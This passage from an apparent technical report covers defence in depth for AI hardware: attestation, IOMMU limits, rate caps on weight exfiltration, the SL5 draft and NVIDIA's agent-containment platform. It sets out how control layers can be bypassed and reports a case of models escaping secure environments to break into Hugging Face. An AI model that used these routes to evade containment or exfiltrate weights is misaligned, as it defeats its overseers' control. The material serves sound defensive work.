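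The simplest remedy is for the developer to keep a list of approved processors. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its report or in the certificates that come with it. A developer renting 20 servers from a trusted provider could get their processors' identifiers in advance and refuse to send the model to any other processor.

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai developed at the Japanese company Acompany, does this with certificates. The organisation that manages a server signs a certificate containing the processor's identifier. The verifier checks the normal attestation report and then compares the two identifiers. An attacker can't use a key extracted from their own machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the wrong processor.

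In Sakurai's tests on Intel servers, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The design also covers AMD and Arm processors, although Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no production hardware was available. Intel now ships a similar feature, Platform Ownership Endorsements, but only for its own processors. AMD also has one, but it seems intended for cloud providers, so a smaller company may be unable to use it.

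All these methods depend on the honesty of the organisation that signs the certificates. Sakurai does not cover attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers, so a dishonest landlord could sign genuine-looking certificates for machines it had tampered with. If someone steals a key from a registered server, forged reports will pass the check until somebody notices and revokes the certificate. The methods protect against impostors, but they do very little for a developer who doesn't trust the landlord.

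NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the company's newest design, a Vera Rubin system that places 72 accelerators and 36 of NVIDIA's own processors in one protected area. This would remove the dependence on Intel's or AMD's TEE, but the buyer would rely on NVIDIA for both the accelerators and the processors. NVIDIA also offers a version for dedicated machines that it says keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, and a buyer should ask whether the processors' memory encryption still gives the same result each time the same data is written to the same address.

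## What defence in depth requires

Defence in depth means combining safeguards so that a machine stays safe when one of them fails. Attestation, a restrictive IOMMU and a separate stop circuit each close some routes around control firmware and leave others open, so a developer needs more than one. How much a combination helps depends mostly on whether its safeguards can fail together.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

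Suppose ten parts of a machine can each bypass the control firmware alone, and each has, for illustration, a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. If the parts fail independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one bypass is about 9.6%.

Harm is less likely when several safeguards would all have to fail before it occurs. If two independent safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%.

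Real safeguards often share something, such as a power supply, a software library or an administrator's password. A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards through one shared cause. Reliability engineers often allow for it with a beta factor, β, the share of a safeguard's failures that have a common cause. If each safeguard's chance of failing, p, is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the chance that both fail is about:

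> ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p = (0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

That is 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third safeguard that shares the cause barely helps:

| Safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| One | 1% |
| Two, independent | 0.01% |
| Two that share a cause (β = 0.1) | 0.108% |
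| Three that share the cause | 0.100% |
| Two that share the cause and one that doesn't | 0.001% |

The last two designs have the same number of safeguards, but one is about 90 times more likely to fail than the other.

### Why an attacker makes these figures optimistic

Independence is a fair assumption for many accidents. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes silent data corruption, in which a processor or accelerator gets a calculation wrong. According to the draft, many defective chips pass manufacturers' tests. Running the same calculation on two chips would catch most of these errors, because two chips are unlikely to have the same defect.

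An attack differs from a random fault because someone who finds a flaw in one BMC can use it on every server with the same firmware. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 such servers. If each has a 1% chance of a random fault in a year, about ten will fail, and the others can take over their work. If there is instead a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in the shared firmware that year, probably no server will fail, but all 1,000 might. Both cases average ten failures, but spare servers help only with random faults.

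An attacker can also keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Attackers will also look for whatever the safeguards have in common, so a beta factor estimated from past accidents is probably too low.

The arithmetic is useful for comparing designs even if nobody knows the true probabilities, but it is a poor basis for telling a customer that a machine has a 0.01% chance of failure.

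### Six requirements for a machine of mixed origin

The failures in the preceding sections and the arithmetic above suggest six requirements:

1. List every part that can affect the protected action.
2. Name someone to check each assumption.
3. Restrict what each part can reach.
4. Place a limit beyond the parts it guards against.
5. Detect changes to the parts.
6. Restore altered parts from a trusted copy.

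The list should start from the action to be prevented, because an inventory of parts doesn't show what each part can do. If the rule is that no model weights leave the server, an engineer can start at each network port and ask what could send data through it. The engineer would find the main processor and the DPU, but also the BMC, which may have its own port. Guo and Tomlinson name BMCs, boot firmware, network cards, graphics processors and storage controllers as components that can bypass many traditional security controls.

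Each entry brings assumptions with it, and as with seL4's published list, someone still has to check them.

Restricting reach reduces the number of parts that can bypass the control. If each part independently has a 1% chance of doing so, cutting ten parts to five lowers the chance of a bypass from 9.6% to 4.9%. A limit enforced by a separate device lowers the risk much more, because that device must also fail before any harm occurs. If it has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of harm is about 0.1%, even with all ten parts.

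That figure holds only if none of the ten parts can affect the limit. If just one of them can also switch the limit off, the chance rises to about 1.1%. This is why the robot's stop circuit has its own sensor and wiring.

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) recommend that a device protect its firmware and critical settings from unauthorised changes, detect any change that gets through, and recover to a trustworthy state. Detection matters even when protection is strong, because protection sometimes fails, as Supermicro's check on new BMC firmware did.

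Recovery requires a copy of the firmware that the attacker couldn't have changed along with the original, so the copy should be in storage that the running firmware can't write to. If the copy also contains the flaw that let the attacker in, restoring it removes the attacker's code but leaves the machine open to the same attack, so the owner also needs a corrected version.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on building limits into AI hardware, describes rollback protection, which makes a device refuse firmware whose version number is too low. This stops an attacker from reinstalling old, flawed firmware, but it could also make the device refuse an out-of-date recovery copy. The owner has to renew the copy with each update and test that the device accepts it.

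### The requirements applied to the rented server

For the example server, a developer's plan might look like this:

| Route | Control | Evidence to ask for | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The BMC starts the server from another disk image | Isolated management network, internal channel off, encrypted disks | The provider's written answers, and a test from the operating system | The provider's own administrators |
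| Someone alters the boot firmware | A separate chip that checks it and restores a trusted copy | Signed measurements from startup | Flaws in the approved version |
| The DPU changes main memory | An IOMMU table limited to the card's buffers | The table's settings, and a test transfer that the IOMMU blocks | Data in the buffers, and perhaps the accelerators' memory |
| A program on an accelerator flips bits | Error correction and the IOMMU | Both settings, and the error log | Errors too large to correct |
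| The AI system takes over the operating system | Control firmware in a separate virtual machine, with no network access when it stops | A drill that stops the control firmware | Routes that avoid the network check |
| Any part sends out the model's weights | A rate limit on the cable outside the server | Measured throughput | Small secrets, such as keys |

The rate limit is the server's closest equivalent to the robot's relay. As long as every cable out of the server passes through it, it works whichever part misbehaves, including one the developer forgot to list.

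The developer can run some of these tests alone, such as sending the BMC a command from the operating system and confirming that the BMC rejects it. Much of the other evidence comes from the provider, so a developer who doubts the provider's honesty can't resolve that doubt by asking more questions, and should keep valuable models off the machine.

### What the SL5 draft asks for

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) sets similar requirements but assumes a far stronger attacker, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, because the non-profit behind it, the SL5 Task Force, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

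For traffic between sites, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. An attacker who can break one company's device must still break the other's. This requirement follows the NSA's "Rule of Two" and is meant directly to lower the beta factor.

Adding a second device makes the link less reliable. If each device is out of service 1% of the time and the link must stop when either fails, the link is down about 2% of the time. The draft lists backup arrangements for such devices among its open questions.

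Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers. A buyer should ask for more than that, because competing server manufacturers had all used the same faulty EDK II boot code. Two encryption devices with different brand names could likewise contain the same software library or chip.

The draft also puts a physical cap on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. A cap works even if nobody notices the theft. For the 140 GB model in the earlier hashing example, the effect would be:

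| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 140 GB |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 19 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 13 days |
| 10 kilobits a second | 3.5 years |

Ten kilobits a second is roughly 200 words of plain text a second, which would suit a small research team but not a public chatbot. A thief could also compress the weights. Storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the time needed to extract them from 3.5 years to less than 11 months, with some loss in the model's quality. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. They suggest processing answers before sending them out, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning.

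Each accelerator would have to control access to its own memory by the host, the server it is installed in. An administrator with full control of the host couldn't override the accelerator's restrictions. The accelerator would block the host's access before decrypting any data and restore it only after encrypting the results.

Buyers would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They would check that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid signatures and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is good at finding common defects. A sample of 300 from a large delivery has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty accelerator if 1% are faulty, but the chance falls to about 3% if an attacker has altered one accelerator in 10,000. Even if the sample includes the altered accelerator, a dormant hardware Trojan could pass all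 three tests.

For supplier review, the draft relies on SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk. Thiergart and colleagues draw several duties from it:

- Keep an inventory of suppliers, with a rating for how critical each one is.
- Assess every supplier continuously against the same criteria.
- Pass security requirements down through contracts to subcontractors.
- Check parts for counterfeits, origin and configuration, and inspect critical hardware physically.

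These duties would have improved the robot developer's chances of learning about the motor controller's service port. But a supplier inventory doesn't list the routes through which each component can affect a system. It might have a single line for NVIDIA, although the company's accelerators and network card can affect the server in quite different ways.

### What the draft leaves unresolved

Accelerators that meet the draft's requirements may not be on sale in time. Thiergart and colleagues list their availability as an open question. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that lets an accelerator protect its memory without trusting the main processor, but it is not a commercial product. They also warn that security features must enter a chip's design years before manufacture, so a customer who asks for them after the chip is on sale is too late.

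Another unsolved problem is that permitted operations can be combined to cause harm. Even if an accelerator accepts only signed programs that are each harmless alone, a compromised server could run them in an order that leaks data. This resembles McLean's result that secure systems can leak when combined. The draft suggests letting the accelerator enforce an approved sequence, or merging the steps into larger programs that engineers have checked as a whole. It is also unclear whether either approach would be practical for training and running large models.

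Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the bandwidth cap. They also aren't sure that a long-distance connection can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series. If it can't, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across distant data centres.

These admissions make the draft more useful, because a buyer can tell which requirements to put in a contract now and which depend on further research. It is still a first draft, and a company that met every requirement would still need the many ordinary security measures it leaves out.

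NIST's data-centre draft is broader and less specific. Guo and Tomlinson call firmware integrity threats among the most significant to AI data centres, and say that hardware roots of trust are effective against them. They also recommend zero trust, which treats every request as a potential threat, even from inside the network. The two recommendations are harder to reconcile than the draft implies, because Guo and Tomlinson define a root of trust as "inherently trusted". Zero trust can reduce what depends on that component, but someone must still be accountable for it. The draft leaves the supply chain's place in overall data-centre security to separate work.

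### One supplier or several

A developer can avoid some problems at the boundaries between parts by buying the whole platform from one company. With ten suppliers, up to 45 pairs could have conflicting assumptions about each other, as the Jeep's parts did. A single company can test its parts together, and a customer with a problem knows whom to call.

The disadvantage is that one company's parts may share code, signing keys, engineers and an update system. To compare the designs, suppose that each supplier has a 1% chance of compromise, and that a compromised supplier's parts all act against the customer:

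| Design | Chance that the protection fails |
|---|---|
| Ten suppliers, no separate limit | 9.6% |
| One supplier, which also makes the limit | 1% |
| Ten suppliers, and a limit from an eleventh | 0.1% |
| One supplier, and a limit from another | 0.01% |

A developer should buy the platform from few companies, because each extra supplier of parts that can bypass the control adds a risk. It should buy the limit that guards against those parts from a different company, so that one compromised supplier can't defeat both. The table is too simple to settle every case, since a very large supplier may be a more tempting target than a small one but may also be better defended. Even so, the 1% risk for a single-supplier design can't fall below that supplier's own chance of compromise, however many safeguards the design adds.

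NVIDIA's robot products illustrate the choice. NVIDIA describes IGX Thor as a module that combines AI computing with built-in safety hardware, so one fault in the module's power supply or firmware might affect both. The company also offers a design that makes the sensing more independent by adding cameras around the worksite, which could see a person whom the robot's own sensors miss. But if the cameras' warning reaches the wheels only through the module, a fault in the module could still disable both safeguards. A robot built this way would still benefit from a relay made by another company.

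### NVIDIA's platform for containing AI agents

In September 2026, NVIDIA proposed the Open Agent Safety Platform, which it describes as a layer that enforces limits on AI agents in both software and hardware (NVIDIA, 2026). The platform's two main parts are OpenShell and Sentry.

OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, a confined environment with limited access to files and networks. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's outgoing requests. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the software denies access by default and can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps real passwords and keys out of the agent's environment. However, OpenShell runs on the server's processors, so an agent that gained full control of the operating system might be able to disable it.

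Sentry is meant to help in that situation because it runs on a BlueField-4 DPU, outside the server's operating system. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that in one NVIDIA system design, the card sits on the path between an agent and its AI model. Sentry can therefore watch the agent's activity independently, and quarantine and stop the agent if it tries to cross its software boundary.

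Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an experiment in which NVIDIA had agents try to get write access to a protected software repository. Over twelve sessions totalling nine hours, an AI reviewer made 416 permission decisions and wrongly approved one request that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

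The result illustrates well why two safeguards should work differently. One was a model's judgement, and the other was a software check on what the policy allowed. The result is weak evidence of the second check's reliability, because the reviewer's mistake gave that check only one reported chance to fail. NVIDIA also ran the experiment itself. The reported result concerns OpenShell, so it doesn't show how well Sentry works.

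NVIDIA made a much larger claim at the launch. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* quotes NVIDIA vice-president Justin Boitano telling reporters that "this new security platform could have stopped the breach". ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* includes his condition that AI companies would have needed to use it early on to evaluate their models.

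NVIDIA made this claim about its own product while it was also buying Hugging Face. A system that denies access by default would plausibly have stopped agents from reaching an outside network. But the models had escaped from environments that were already supposed to be secure, and a new platform helps only if its operator writes the right policy and every route out passes through the platform's check. In a convincing test, someone other than NVIDIA would rebuild the July environment with the platform in place and let the same models try to escape again.

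An organisation can work with the platform without using Sentry, its optional hardware part. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that more than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic and Microsoft. ITPro's list of supporters did not include OpenAI. Boitano wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to use the platform to monitor their training.

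NVIDIA says that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. In five milliseconds, a connection of 100 gigabits a second can carry about 62 MB, which is a tiny fraction of a large model but far more than a list of passwords. Sentry also has to detect a problem before it can act, and detection may take much longer than the quarantine itself.

Moving enforcement to the DPU changes whom the developer has to trust. In a related design, BlueField Astra, NVIDIA moves the management of a server's network connections to the DPU, which avoids new dependencies on the server's operating system. This makes the DPU's own security more important, and researchers have already bypassed secure boot on the previous model, BlueField-3.

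A flaw in the card's firmware could also cause many systems to fail at once. NVIDIA says that every compute and storage system in its Vera Rubin platform contains a BlueField-4, and presents this as a consistent foundation for security, but it means that one flaw could affect them all. Sentry is a sensible second safeguard for a developer who mainly fears what an AI agent might do to its server, but it would do little against a compromised card unless a separate limit is in place beyond the card.

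### Guarantees built into accelerators

Petrie and Aarne propose hardware that would let an AI developer prove to others how it uses its accelerators. For example, a developer could show, without revealing its methods, that a training run had stayed below an agreed amount of computation. The UK research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

The design has two parts. A guarantee processor monitors an accelerator and checks its use against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In the strongest version, the accelerator's data passes through the guarantee processor, so the check doesn't rely on self-reported usage. The network card is a promising place for this check because a large training job needs many accelerators that exchange data.

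The design could also help with control firmware, because the server's operating system would have no control over the rules. But whoever makes the guarantee processor would become part of the trusted computing base. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open so that outsiders can look for backdoors. This reduces the need to trust the designer, but someone still has to confirm that the factory built the processor as designed.

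They compare four ways to add such a system:

| Method | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into the accelerator | Best security and access to data | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation |
| Add it to existing accelerators | Faster, and relies less on the manufacturer | Easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator |
| Change the accelerator's firmware | Quick, and harder to alter than ordinary software | Auditors can't easily check a proprietary chip |
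| Change only the software | Quick | Easiest to modify or replace |

The most secure method would need years to take full effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the feature to all leading designs might take one to four years, and that older accelerators would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, which makes 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, accelerators without the feature would remain useful until some time between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

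To enforce promises about future use, the enclosure might have to disable an accelerator permanently when it detects tampering. A faulty sensor could then destroy a working accelerator, and an attacker who triggered the sensors could shut down a data centre. The enclosure therefore belongs on the developer's list of parts that can affect the machine.

### Cost, speed and what a small buyer can ask for

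Petrie and Aarne guess that an extra cost of 1% to 2% would typically be a significant burden for AI developers. The threshold might be 5% if regulations required the hardware, and 20% with strong support from the people in charge. These are rough guesses about what people would tolerate, not about what the hardware would cost.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. Suppose a safeguard wrongly stops each accelerator once every 1,000 days. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would then average ten false alarms a day. Guo and Tomlinson note that one failed machine can halt a training run that takes weeks. They recommend saving progress regularly and repeating only the lost work, which would also make it easier to keep a strict safeguard on. Without such measures, operators will be tempted to loosen it.

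A buyer's influence over hardware security also depends on its size. A company that orders hundreds of thousands of accelerators can ask for a security feature while the next chip is still being designed, but a developer who rents 20 servers has to accept what is already in them. The SL5 draft mentions Trusted Foundry, a US programme of vetted chip makers, but private companies can't use it unless they are working for the government.

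Published standards can give small buyers some of the leverage they lack. In May 2026 the European standards body ETSI published *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*. The chair of the responsible committee called it a significant step towards concrete requirements for the platform itself, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. A renter can cite such a document in a contract instead of writing requirements from scratch. The provider may still refuse, but refusing will be harder if larger customers are asking for the same thing.

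Governments could add to that pressure as buyers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, from the law firm Wiley, points out that expectations in NIST's draft could become part of US federal purchasing requirements and wider commercial practice. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further, proposing a national programme that would include hardware security. Small developers could benefit from features that governments and large companies had paid to develop, but probably only years later.

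In the meantime, a small developer should start with the measures that need nobody's permission. Listing the parts and the assumptions each one relies on takes staff time but no new hardware. For the warehouse robot, the developer can also buy a relay, a wheel-speed sensor and some cable from ordinary industrial suppliers and use them to set a speed limit that no chip on the robot can override. A developer that rents a server can't install anything in the provider's building without consent, but it can ask for a rate limit on the cable in the contract, or keep its most valuable model on machines it owns.
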